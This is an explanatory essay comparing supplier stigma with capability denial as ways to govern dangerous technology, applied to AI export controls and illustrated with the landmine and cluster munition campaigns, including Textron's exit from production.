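# Stigmatising suppliers or denying capabilities: two strategies for governing dangerous AI

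## What is the difference between stigmatising suppliers and denying capabilities?

Supply-side stigma and capability denial are two strategies for limiting a dangerous technology. Supply-side stigma is pressure that makes suppliers lose reputation, customers, staff, finance or legal standing for supplying a product. Capability denial means keeping the inputs to a dangerous capability, or the finished product, from chosen actors or from everyone. Campaigners have used stigma against the makers of landmines and cluster munitions. Governments have used denial against would-be builders of nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and the United States now uses it to hold back advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in China. A supplier here is anyone who makes, sells, finances or hosts the technology. In AI, that includes chipmakers, model developers, cloud firms that rent out computing power, and resellers.

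Stigmatising suppliers aims to make them unwilling to sell a dangerous technology, while denying capabilities aims to stop buyers from obtaining it. A bank that stops lending to an arms maker, or an engineer who turns down a job there, leaves the firm free to continue but hopes its managers will decide the business is not worth the trouble. This fails when the supplier has no reason to care about the stigma. Denial can work even when the supplier is willing, since an export ban can stop a sale that both sides want, but it fails when the buyer finds another way to obtain the technology.

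### How stigma reaches a supplier

Much of the research on stigma comes from finance, where people wanted to know whether campaigns against tobacco or apartheid had hurt their targets. Smith School's *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (2013), an Oxford University report, drew on those campaigns to predict what would happen to oil and coal firms. According to the report, customers, subcontractors and potential employees avoid a stigmatised firm, and partners cancel contracts and mergers. Politicians prefer to deal with "clean" companies, and governments may exclude a stigmatised one from public tenders or refuse it licences. The report also claims that stigma on one small area of a large firm may threaten sales across the whole company, which is important for AI because many suppliers are very large companies.

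Lawsuits can also put pressure on suppliers. In the mid-1990s Mississippi sued the tobacco industry to recover what the state had spent on treating smokers, which opened the way for other states to sue. Such a case hurts a firm financially well before any judgment, because investors have to allow for a bill of unknown size.

Professional standing is harder to measure in money. The American Cancer Society and other health bodies were among the first to sell tobacco shares, in the 1980s, because they found the product contrary to their missions. The sums were small, but doctors, scientists and university trustees could see from the sales what respectable people now thought of the industry. Campaigners still work this way. According to the International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear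 Weapons prompted local protests by publishing reports on companies that invest in nuclear weapons production and universities that take part in it.

Stigma can also lead to legislation. In almost every campaign the Smith School reviewed, campaigners successfully lobbied for laws restricting the stigmatised firms. The Smith School ranks this among the most important effects of stigma, ahead of any direct effect on share prices.

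Stigmatising suppliers depends on an audience that disapproves of them, and audiences change their minds. European investors spent years excluding arms makers, partly to protect their own reputations. ARES Group's *Public Acceptability and ESG vs. Defence Exceptionalism* (2026) describes how the war in Ukraine then forced governments and financiers to reconsider. A product is hard to stigmatise once states urgently want it, even if it had a bad reputation before.

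### When a supplier gives up a product

A simple model, devised for this reference, helps to compare the cases. A supplier leaves a product line when the losses that the line causes elsewhere exceed the line's own profit:

*lost profit on other sales + dearer capital + legal exposure > profit from the line*

The left-hand side should include only losses that would stop if the firm left the business. The firm must still pay damages for past sales after it leaves, so those damages give it no reason to leave.

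Suppose a conglomerate earns 10 million a year from a stigmatised product (all numbers here are invented). Some customers stop buying its other goods, which costs it 8 million in profit. Lenders and shareholders want a higher return, which costs 4 million, and the firm expects 3 million a year in avoidable legal costs. These losses total 15 million, so the firm would be 5 million better off without the product. Its managers could drop it for that reason alone, without any moral view of it.

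A firm that earns the same 10 million but sells nothing else has no other sales to lose, so the 8 million loss doesn't apply. Legal costs and more expensive capital still cut its profit to 3 million, but leaving would cut it to zero. The firm will therefore stay until the pressure costs it the whole 10 million. Its customers are unlikely to add to that pressure, since they came for the product that others object to.

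Pressure may even make such a firm behave worse. Research published by the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment found that heavily polluting companies raised their emissions when their capital became more expensive. Cleaner production needed money up front, and carrying on as before was the quickest way to earn cash. If single-product firms in other industries respond the same way, a spyware company short of money would look for more customers and be less choosy about them.

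Evidence from the arms industry supports the conglomerate half of the model. *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries* (Durand and Vergne, 2015) found that media attacks make an arms company more likely to sell off arms assets. Attacks on the company itself had the largest effect, followed by attacks on close peers and then on more distant ones. But somebody buys those assets, and if the buyer is a specialist with little else to protect, production continues at a firm that is harder to shame.

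Large, diversified firms are also partly shielded from stigma. An earlier study by Vergne, summarised by the Smith School, examined the 210 largest makers of weapon systems between 1996 and 2007. It found that firms active in several categories drew less disapproval because people paid less attention to the stigmatised part of their business. The firm with the most to lose is therefore also the one outsiders are most likely to overlook, which is a good reason for campaigners to name companies individually.

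The model implies that suppliers can become harder to push out towards the end of a campaign. Suppose three suppliers earn 10 million each and two of them leave. If demand stays the same, the third could earn up to 30 million, and it would take up to three times as much pressure to make it leave.

### How much investors can do

Divestment, which means selling or refusing to hold a company's shares or debt because of what it supplies, is the most visible form of stigma and probably the most overrated. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models divestment with a condition much like the one above. When ethical investors shun a polluting firm, fewer people are left to share its risk, so its share price falls and raising capital costs it more. The firm cleans up if that extra cost exceeds the cost of cleaning up. With realistic numbers, ethical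 investors had to control more than 20% of funds before any polluter would clean up, and at the time they controlled 10% at most.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, are more pessimistic. In their formula, the effect on a shunned firm's cost of capital depends on the share of capital that socially conscious investors hold, the share of firms they avoid, and how closely the returns of shunned and acceptable firms move together. In the United States, these investors hold under 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of firms. The returns move together very closely, so other investors will buy the unwanted shares at a tiny discount. The cost of capital therefore rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. For a firm with $1 billion of capital, that is $44,000 a year, which would be very little compared with a profit of $10 million. Socially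 conscious investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

*Climate Capitalists*, a study of what companies report about their own cost of capital on conference calls, found a larger effect. Between 2016 and 2023, greener firms' reported cost of capital averaged about one percentage point less than that of polluting firms, a gap worth 10 million dollars a year on the same billion. The two groups' figures had been close before then. Berk and van Binsbergen looked at share prices, whereas this study looked at the cost managers perceive, which may affect their decisions even if share prices do not bear it out. But the shift in perceptions came with a surge of sustainable investing across whole markets, a much larger force than a campaign against one product. It seems safer to treat the investor channel as weak on its own, except for small firms with thinly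 traded shares, and borrowers in countries with few banks, where the Smith School expected withdrawals to have more effect.

### What denial withholds

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its output. Training requires specialised chips in large data centres, known together as compute. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Running the finished model takes far less compute. The weights are a file, so a copy costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Developers also need know-how, meaning the methods, data recipes and practical skill for building or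 using a model.

That gives a government or company four things to withhold: compute, weights, access to models, and know-how.

Compute is the most tangible capability to deny. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons and want states to track high-end chips and stop smuggling. Chips are easiest to police when a dangerous activity needs many of them in one place. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a full regime that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, require all large groups of chips to be in monitored data centres, and closely track chip production. People could keep running existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If a model were dangerous merely to run, inspectors would also have to find and monitor small groups of chips, which would be a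 much larger job.

Controls on compute also become somewhat less effective every year, because better methods reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two further ways to reduce the compute needed by starting from someone else's model. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can give comparable capabilities for much less compute. Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

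Controlling weights is more like guarding a secret than tracking cargo. A developer can protect them from thieves and decline to publish them. If it publishes them, the result is an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. As a further defence against theft, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes proposals for models that run only on particular hardware, so that stolen weights would be of little use without it.

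A company that keeps its model's weights private can still sell access. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers, while the model stays on machines the company controls. The company can check who its customers are, refuse some requests and close accounts. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the way firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. Access is the only target of denial that a supplier can withdraw after granting it, though the supplier cannot take back what a customer has already learned or copied from the answers.

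Know-how that people can write down is the hardest thing to keep from spreading, while practical skill spreads less easily. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the secrets behind better training methods are often small pieces of knowledge, which a researcher can take to a new employer or explain in conversation.

American export controls have moved through these targets roughly in order of difficulty. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes three stages. From October 2022, the United States tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. A framework in January 2025 was the first to cover the weights of the most advanced closed models. In June 2026, the United States required a licence for access to particular models.

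### Why denial must hold at every source

A buyer needs only one source. It may try a licensed seller, a seller in another country, a smuggler, a thief, a free download or its own engineers, and denial works only if all of them fail. Suppose each source has a 95% chance of failing, independently of the others (again an invented figure). With ten sources, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With twenty it is about 36%, so the buyer will probably succeed even though each source is still 95% likely to fail.

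Official US policy, set out in the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, is that controls by one country on items widely available abroad are generally less effective, and that controls work best when many countries apply them together. In the nuclear trade, for example, Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons programme when suppliers form a cartel. Without a cartel, suppliers compete for market share and buyers play them off against each other, which in Gheorghe's account is how nuclear technology spreads.

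For AI, the obvious other source is open-weight models. They lagged less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international panel of experts. A company that refuses a customer its best model therefore denies that customer at most the capabilities that the best open-weight model lacks.

Some suppliers will also ignore the stigma, and how much that matters depends on the product. If nine out of ten landmine factories close, armies will probably lay fewer mines and fewer people will step on them. But if one developer out of ten publishes a dangerous model, everyone can have it, even if the other nine keep theirs private.

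### Tools that do both

In practice a single measure often belongs to both strategies. A blacklist is the clearest example. The U.S. Code requires the president to enforce export controls partly through lists of foreign persons who threaten national security or foreign policy. The best known is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names parties to whom exports of American items need a licence that the department usually refuses. Being listed denies a company American parts and software. It also stigmatises the company, because the list is public and banks, customers and job applicants can read an official judgment that the company is disreputable. Washington has used the list to stigmatise vendors of commercial spyware. If a listed company then shrinks, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the loss of parts or the loss of customers.

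Stigma can also deny capabilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists international norms about the release of weights, alongside regulation and better security, among the ways to keep capable models from spreading. Such a norm works through the developer's reputation, and if the developer gives in, every buyer loses that source at once. The law can also enforce stigma, as Massachusetts did when it required complete divestment from tobacco and barred future holdings.

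### Four kinds of trade control

Governments were choosing between forms of denial long before AI. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023), a University of Maryland report, sorts the approaches the United States has tried into four types. Three are forms of denial. The fourth, cooperative management, works mainly by giving countries reasons not to want the dangerous use.

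| Approach | How it works | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral access denial | One country tries to keep a technology from everyone else by its own efforts | American nuclear secrecy after 1945 | Others develop the technology themselves |
| Allies versus adversaries | Like-minded countries share technology with each other and withhold it from rivals | Western limits on sales to the Soviet bloc | Allies learn to make the goods and may want to sell them |
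| Suppliers against seekers | Countries that have the technology, including rivals, agree on what to withhold from those that want it | The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1974 | Excluded countries resent it and build their own |
| Cooperative management | Suppliers and users agree on rules for acceptable use, with inspections | The 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty | Agreement is slow, and cheating is hard to answer |

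The American attempt to keep the atomic bomb to itself shows how denying capabilities can fail. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 classified all information about making nuclear weapons, whatever its source. This shut out even Britain and Canada, which had helped build the first bombs. According to Gallagher and colleagues, American leaders wrongly believed that they could monopolise the world's uranium and that Soviet scientists were too backward to succeed soon. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

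The Nonproliferation Treaty offered countries a bargain instead of denying them nuclear technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear states would eventually disarm. Only five countries are now outside the treaty. To supplement the bargain, suppliers drew up a list of items they would sell only under safeguards, and later formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Gallagher and colleagues judge cooperative arrangements weaker on paper than denial but more successful and longer-lasting. They read the record as showing that denial slowed determined countries but rarely stopped them, and they call it a stopgap at best.

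Stigma against suppliers is not in the table because the table covers only government measures that affect trade. Stigma can still support any of the four measures, for example by making a company reluctant to undercut a suppliers' agreement.

How well denial works also depends on what the technology is made of. Denial may be feasible where hardware passes through a chokepoint, a hard-to-replace stage of the supply chain that few firms control, or where production requires costly facilities and skills learned only through practice. Gallagher and colleagues expect denial to fail for a technology that is almost entirely software. In 2023 they thought the most powerful governments and companies would regard controls on AI as neither feasible nor desirable. By then the US government had restricted AI chips, the part of AI most like the hardware they thought a government might control.

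## Why did so many states and companies stop making landmines?

Campaigners against other weapons often cite landmines as proof that stigma works. An antipersonnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it, touches it or comes close, and it can stay live for decades after a war ends. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and about 40 of them stopped. A minister proposed the Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Treaty, in 1996, and countries signed it only fourteen months later, in 1997. But five European countries have since left it, and two of them plan to make mines again.

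Campaigners put most of their effort into governments rather than companies, because armies buy most factory-made mines. A government that gives up mines also closes its own manufacturers' home market. Most manufacturers stopped because their government banned production or stopped placing orders.

### From Cambodian hospitals to a treaty

The campaign against landmines started from evidence of harm to civilians. In 1991 Asia Watch, a division of Human Rights Watch, and Physicians for Human Rights published *The Coward's War*, an investigation of mines in Cambodia which estimated that one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb. In October 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Red Cross surgeons were reporting similar injuries from several wars, and in 1994 the Red Cross also called for a ban.

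Before the campaign to ban landmines, diplomats had mostly treated them as a lawful weapon that some armies used badly. A 1980 UN convention limited where armies could lay mines and required records of some minefields. Campaigners argued that the design itself was at fault, because a child can set off a mine as easily as a soldier can, and a mine can stay armed after a ceasefire. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998) calls their technique "grafting", because they linked the case against mines to the old rule against indiscriminate weapons and the existing taboo on poison gas. Governments that wanted to keep mines then had to defend them in public, which few had ever needed to do.

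Governments first gave way on exports. The United States had exported more than five million antipersonnel mines to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992. In October 1992, at the urging of Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans, Congress halted these exports for a year, and it kept renewing the halt. This was easy to ask for because the American army could keep its own mines. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called on other exporters to follow, and dozens of countries declared moratoria, including some that did not intend to give up their own stocks. An export moratorium denies capabilities, because it keeps the finished product from foreign buyers, but governments adopted these moratoria under pressure from stigma.

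To get a ban, supporters had to get around the countries that objected, because the UN talks on mines worked by consensus and any participant could block one. In May 1996 the talks produced amended rules that still let armies use mines that self-destructed after a set time or lay in marked, guarded fields. These rules suited countries rich enough to make self-destructing mines.

In October 1996, Canada hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting governments to return fourteen months later to sign a finished ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes the strategy as a partnership between campaigners and a group of small and middle powers that deliberately bypassed the UN's consensus rule. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds vote could settle a dispute. The United States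 asked for an exception for Korea, permission to keep antipersonnel mines packaged with anti-tank mines, and a nine-year delay. The other delegations refused, and 122 countries signed the treaty in December without the United States.

Members promise never to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they cannot join with reservations. The largest military powers stayed out because the campaign insisted on a total ban, but the ban made the rule easy to apply. Any antipersonnel mine that a member laid or sold was a violation, whatever kind of fuse it had, and manufacturers had no respectable version left to offer. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines or devices that a soldier sets off by hand. These exclusions made it easier for armies to accept, though Handicap International's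 German fact sheet *Landminen im Faktencheck* points out that anti-vehicle mines can also kill civilians.

### Naming the component makers

American campaigners targeted companies directly. In April 1997 Human Rights Watch published *Exposing the Source*, which named 47 American companies that had helped make antipersonnel mines, their parts or their delivery systems. Many sold ordinary electronic components and were not widely known as arms makers. Human Rights Watch had asked the companies to renounce any future role in mine production, and 17 agreed.

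Motorola, which sold pagers and mobile phones to the public at the time, was the best known of the seventeen. It promised to do what it reasonably could to avoid knowingly selling parts for antipersonnel mines. The word "knowingly" mattered because a chip maker sells through distributors and often cannot tell where its products end up. Alliant Techsystems, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which depended much more on military orders, declined to promise this.

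This mostly fits the model in the previous section, in which a firm drops a product when the losses it causes elsewhere exceed the profit it brings in. Motorola earned almost nothing from mine parts and had a consumer brand to protect. A promise might have annoyed Alliant's most important customer, the Pentagon. But General Electric, which also had a famous consumer brand, refused too, so having other products to protect was not always enough to persuade a firm.

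The companies also gave up little business by making these promises. The United States stopped producing antipersonnel mines in 1997 and has placed no large order since, so nobody knows whether the seventeen companies would have turned down a lucrative contract. Their refusal alone could not have stopped production, because other firms can make most of the parts a mine needs. Naming the companies probably did more as publicity, by showing Americans that familiar firms helped make the weapon while their government was deciding whether to sign the treaty banning it.

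Italy, once one of the largest exporters, had already gone further, halting both exports and production by 1994. Some workers at Valsella, a leading Italian mine maker, campaigned against their own company's product even though their jobs depended on it. This unusual form of supplier stigma shows that pressure can come from inside a firm.

### Who stopped, and who only cut back

The change was very large by the campaign's own count. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), published by the campaign's research arm, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, lists twelve producers, all of them outside the treaty, including China, India, Iran, Myanmar, Pakistan and Russia. The list includes countries that merely keep the right to produce mines, so not all twelve make them every year. According to Global Rift's summary of the 2026 edition, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total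 of more than 55 million mines.

Open trade in landmines had nearly ended by the late 1990s. For most of the time since, the Monitor has found only small, unacknowledged transfers. The decline in trade is probably the best evidence that the ban affected countries that never joined it, because several of the biggest non-members had exported mines and the treaty did not oblige them to stop. The Monitor estimates that stocks outside the treaty also fell, from about 160 million mines in 1999 to fewer than 50 million. Some of that fall would have happened without the ban, because armies also scrap mines that are too old to be reliable.

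The United States has not joined the treaty, but it last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. It then fought two long wars without them, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. American soldiers laid almost no mines even when policy allowed it. President Clinton set a goal of joining the treaty by 2006 if the army could find alternatives, and President George W. Bush dropped that goal. President Obama ruled out production, and any use outside Korea, in 2014. President Trump lifted those limits in 2020, and President Biden restored them in 2022.

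In November 2024, the Biden administration ended 32 years of American restraint on landmine exports by deciding to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a partner at war that needed them. That restraint had lasted through administrations that disagreed about nearly everything else in landmine policy. The treaty's members were holding a review conference in Cambodia at the time, and people injured by mines joined a protest there against the decision, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025).

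### Did armies give up anything they wanted?

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and security, argue that governments gave up anti-personnel mines because they could easily spare them, and that campaigners get too much credit. A basic mine cost a few dollars and seldom decided a battle. European armies no longer expected a Soviet invasion after 1991, and they could still use anti-vehicle mines and artillery.

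The list of non-members supports the realists. China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas stayed out of the treaty, and most of them have a hostile border or a recent war that makes mines attractive. The first countries to join tended to be ones like Canada, which had no land enemy. Most of Russia's neighbours joined later. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief from an Estonian defence institute, reports that Lithuania ratified in 2003, Estonia joined in 2004, Latvia and Ukraine in 2005, and Finland in 2012, followed by Poland. The three Baltic states joined NATO in 2004, so they gave up mines at about the time they gained powerful allies.

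Price and Margarita Petrova, a political scientist who has studied the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, disagree about where the low value of mines came from. They argue that campaigners changed what soldiers and officials believed mines were worth. Military usefulness is partly a matter of judgement, and before the 1990s few people outside the armed forces had asked for evidence of it.

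The campaign against landmines asked whether the weapons were militarily useful. In 1996 the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study of 26 conflicts since 1940 by a retired British brigadier. He found no war in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. They worked as intended only when troops mapped them, watched over them and covered them with fire, which armies under pressure rarely managed. In the same year fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in a newspaper advertisement that a ban would be militarily responsible. Human Rights Watch then published records from the US Army's archives of American mines killing and injuring American soldiers in Korea and Vietnam.

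Realists can also claim this evidence, because if mines really were of little use, the Red Cross study only helped armies learn the truth about their weapon. But the Red Cross already wanted a ban when it produced the study, and many serving officers disagreed with it, including the American commanders responsible for Korea. It is hard to see why anyone would have commissioned the research without the campaign.

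The timing of the ban supports Price and Petrova more strongly. The end of the Cold War made mines less necessary in Europe, but it does not explain why governments banned them entirely. Armies keep many weapons they rarely use, and the 1996 rules allowed governments to let their stocks run down while keeping the right to buy more. Instead, 122 governments signed away the right to have mines only five years after the campaign began, even though no new weapon had replaced them, and those that held stocks agreed to destroy them.

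Finland is the hardest case for the realists to explain. It has a land border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and its army wanted to keep its mines. But it joined the mine ban treaty in 2012, destroyed about a million mines and paid for other weapons to replace them. This suggests that governments joined for more than military reasons, but it does not prove that stigma can outweigh a serious threat, because the Finnish government thought war unlikely at the time.

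Both accounts seem necessary. Low military value explains fairly well which countries joined, while the campaign explains why they joined when they did and accepted a complete ban. Under the supplier model, moderate pressure was enough because governments had little to lose by giving up mines. Landmines are therefore a weaker precedent for products that governments regard as essential.

### What happened when the threat returned

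Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 increased the security risk of staying in the Mine Ban Treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia jointly recommended leaving, saying that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" (Ukrinform, *Poland, Baltic States pulling from anti-personnel landmines convention*). Finland also decided to leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

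The treaty's exit clause gave the countries that withdrew a reason to hurry. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a country that is at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. A country that thinks it may need mines in a war therefore has to withdraw while it is still at peace.

Ukraine had missed that chance, and in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty while it fought Russia. The treaty has no provision for this, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) calls the attempt unlawful. UN News (2025) reported that the Monitor had also found signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones. The Monitor's 2026 edition confirmed that Ukraine was using mines. Ukraine had therefore broken the ban while still a member, after being invaded by Russia, which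 was laying mines on a huge scale.

The war's evidence for the military value of antipersonnel mines is harder to judge. Minefields did a great deal to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, but they also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty has never banned. Antipersonnel mines protect anti-vehicle mines by making it dangerous to clear a path on foot, but this contribution is hard to measure. Human Rights Watch objected in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that the withdrawals unnecessarily put civilians at long-term risk. Governments that expected to face the same army as Ukraine were unwilling to rely on the judgment that the mines were unnecessary.

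The exits support the realists on one important point, because several governments reversed a moral commitment when they became afraid of invasion. But threat doesn't explain everything. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, though its border is short and remote, and Lebanon joined in 2026 despite its own long history of war with a neighbour. So far the stigma has survived almost everywhere except among countries that fear a Russian attack. No country outside the region has followed the five, and after their exits and Lebanon's entry the treaty has 162 members, down from 166 in late 2025.

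Mine casualties have also risen, but the withdrawals had little to do with it. The 2026 edition of the Monitor's report, published on 24 November, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other leftover explosives. That was the highest total since 2020 and, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the mine clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), 10% more than in 2024. The first withdrawals took effect only in the last week of 2025. Just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and neither country has ever joined the treaty. Many of the victims in Syria were returning home after the fall of the Assad government, to land still full of old explosives.

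These counts are also rough. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) put Myanmar's total for the same year at 745, well under half the figure the Monitor published in November. Comparisons between years depend partly on how many casualties researchers find.

New production is the more direct result of the withdrawals. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) warned in November that new use, production and acquisition were undermining the treaty. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of antipersonnel mines. The Finnish plans are a useful test of whether decades of stigma have made companies unwilling to supply the mines.

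The Finnish army's account suggests that some companies are still willing to make landmines. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that the army wants to place a first order for a million mines with domestic manufacturers, with production starting in 2028. It has budgeted about 100 million euros, or roughly 100 euros a mine. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said that about half a dozen Finnish companies had the capacity and that several seemed willing. Some already make explosive charges and grenades, while others are machining firms. The army does not plan to subsidise the start of production. By October 2026 it had signed no contracts and was still finding out who was interested, so the only evidence of the companies' willingness is the army's impression.

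Few of these firms have much to fear from a boycott. A machining firm that sells parts to other businesses has no consumer brand like Motorola's, and its own government now describes the product as necessary for national defence. Campaigners have responded by pressuring governments again. They sent an open letter against the Finnish and Polish purchases to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers (Perttula, 2026, *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat*). If that pressure fails, lenders and shareholders may be the only ones who can make a Finnish mine contract expensive for the company that takes it.

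## Did pressure from investors end the production of cluster munitions?

The campaign against cluster munitions put more direct pressure on lenders and shareholders than the landmine campaign had. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and then kill people years later, as landmines do. In 2016 Textron, the last American company making them, announced that it would stop, and campaigners gave investors some of the credit. The evidence suggests that Textron stopped mainly because it was running out of orders it could fill, though investors may have made the decision easier. The US government has since started buying cluster munitions again, from an Israeli state-owned company.

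### From a treaty to a bank's lending rules

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons. Like the Mine Ban Treaty, it forbids members to assist anyone else in doing what it bans. It doesn't mention investment, so governments have disagreed about whether a bank that lends to a manufacturer is assisting production. Germany, Japan and Sweden have said the treaty does not prohibit investment. By 2017 ten countries had passed laws against investing in producers and 30 more had said they considered such investments prohibited, according to *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*, a statement by Stop Explosive Investments, a campaign led by the Dutch peace organisation PAX.

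The narrow reading of the treaty makes sense for existing shares, because an investor who buys them pays the previous owner, not the manufacturer. A new loan does give the manufacturer money. Even if a conglomerate borrows only to build helicopters, it can then spend more of its own money on cluster munitions.

Belgium outlawed the weapon in 2006 and in 2007 became the first country to ban investment in its manufacturers, before governments had agreed the treaty. The 2007 law covers loans as well as holdings of shares and bonds, but it exempts funds that track a stock market index and loans for a manufacturer's unrelated projects. It also required the government to publish a list of the companies concerned. Years later the government had still not done so, and banks had to work out for themselves which companies they could lend to.

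Many investors copied the exclusions of Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil revenue and owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The fund's ethics council investigates companies and recommends which to exclude. The fund sells its holdings before publishing the decision and the reasons for it, so other investors can follow without doing their own research. It excluded several makers of cluster munitions in 2005, including Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics, and Textron at the end of 2008.

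From 2009 PAX published regular reports, *Worldwide Investments in Cluster Munitions*, in which it named the producers, put their financiers in a "Hall of Shame" and listed institutions with good policies in a "Hall of Fame". By 2017 it credited 88 financial institutions with policies against investing in producers. High street banks were a clever target because, unlike bomb makers, they have millions of customers who might object to their lending.

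### Why Textron stopped

Textron, which makes Cessna aircraft, Bell helicopters and golf carts, also made a cluster munition, the CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon. It released forty small warheads that used heat sensors to search for vehicles and were supposed to destroy or deactivate themselves if they found none. In Providence Business News' *Textron undergoing restructuring, no changes planned for Prov*, a company spokesman called it "entirely unlike conventional cluster bombs". The treaty exempts some weapons of this kind, but only if they carry fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms. The CBU-105 did not qualify because it carried too many submunitions and they were too light.

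By 2016 Textron depended on foreign customers. The US government last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2020), and manufacturers then produced them only for export orders. American law allowed exports only of cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, and Textron's CBU-105 was the only one officials accepted as meeting this standard. This gave Textron a monopoly on American exports, but every sale needed approval from the administration and Congress. India placed a $257 million order in 2011. The administration last notified Congress of a sale in July 2015.

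By then Saudi Arabia was using the weapon in Yemen. *Statement during the Open Society Foundations' Event* (Wareham, 2016) reports that Human Rights Watch investigators found CBU-105s that had failed to work as promised, and evidence of cluster munition attacks in civilian areas. A local reporter in Providence, Rhode Island, where Textron has its headquarters, began asking the company about it. More than 3,000 people signed a petition, and in April 2016 police arrested three activists who had chained themselves to the front doors.

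In May, news broke that the White House had suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. The House of Representatives then narrowly rejected, by 216 votes to 204, an amendment that would have made the suspension harder to reverse (Abramson and Jensen 2016, *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*). Although the vote went Textron's way, the company could expect trouble with any future sale to the region.

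On 30 August, Textron's board decided to end production. The company's *Form 8-K* (2016), its notice to the American financial regulator, gives "reduced orders" as the reason and says the political environment had made export approvals hard to obtain, but does not mention investors. The decision was part of a wider restructuring that also merged the company's lawnmower and golf cart businesses. Textron's spokesman said the protests at headquarters had "played no role".

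A company has good reason to deny that protesters changed its mind, since admitting it would encourage more protests. The regulatory notice deserves more trust because companies can face legal action for misleading investors, but Textron didn't have to list every reason for ending production in it.

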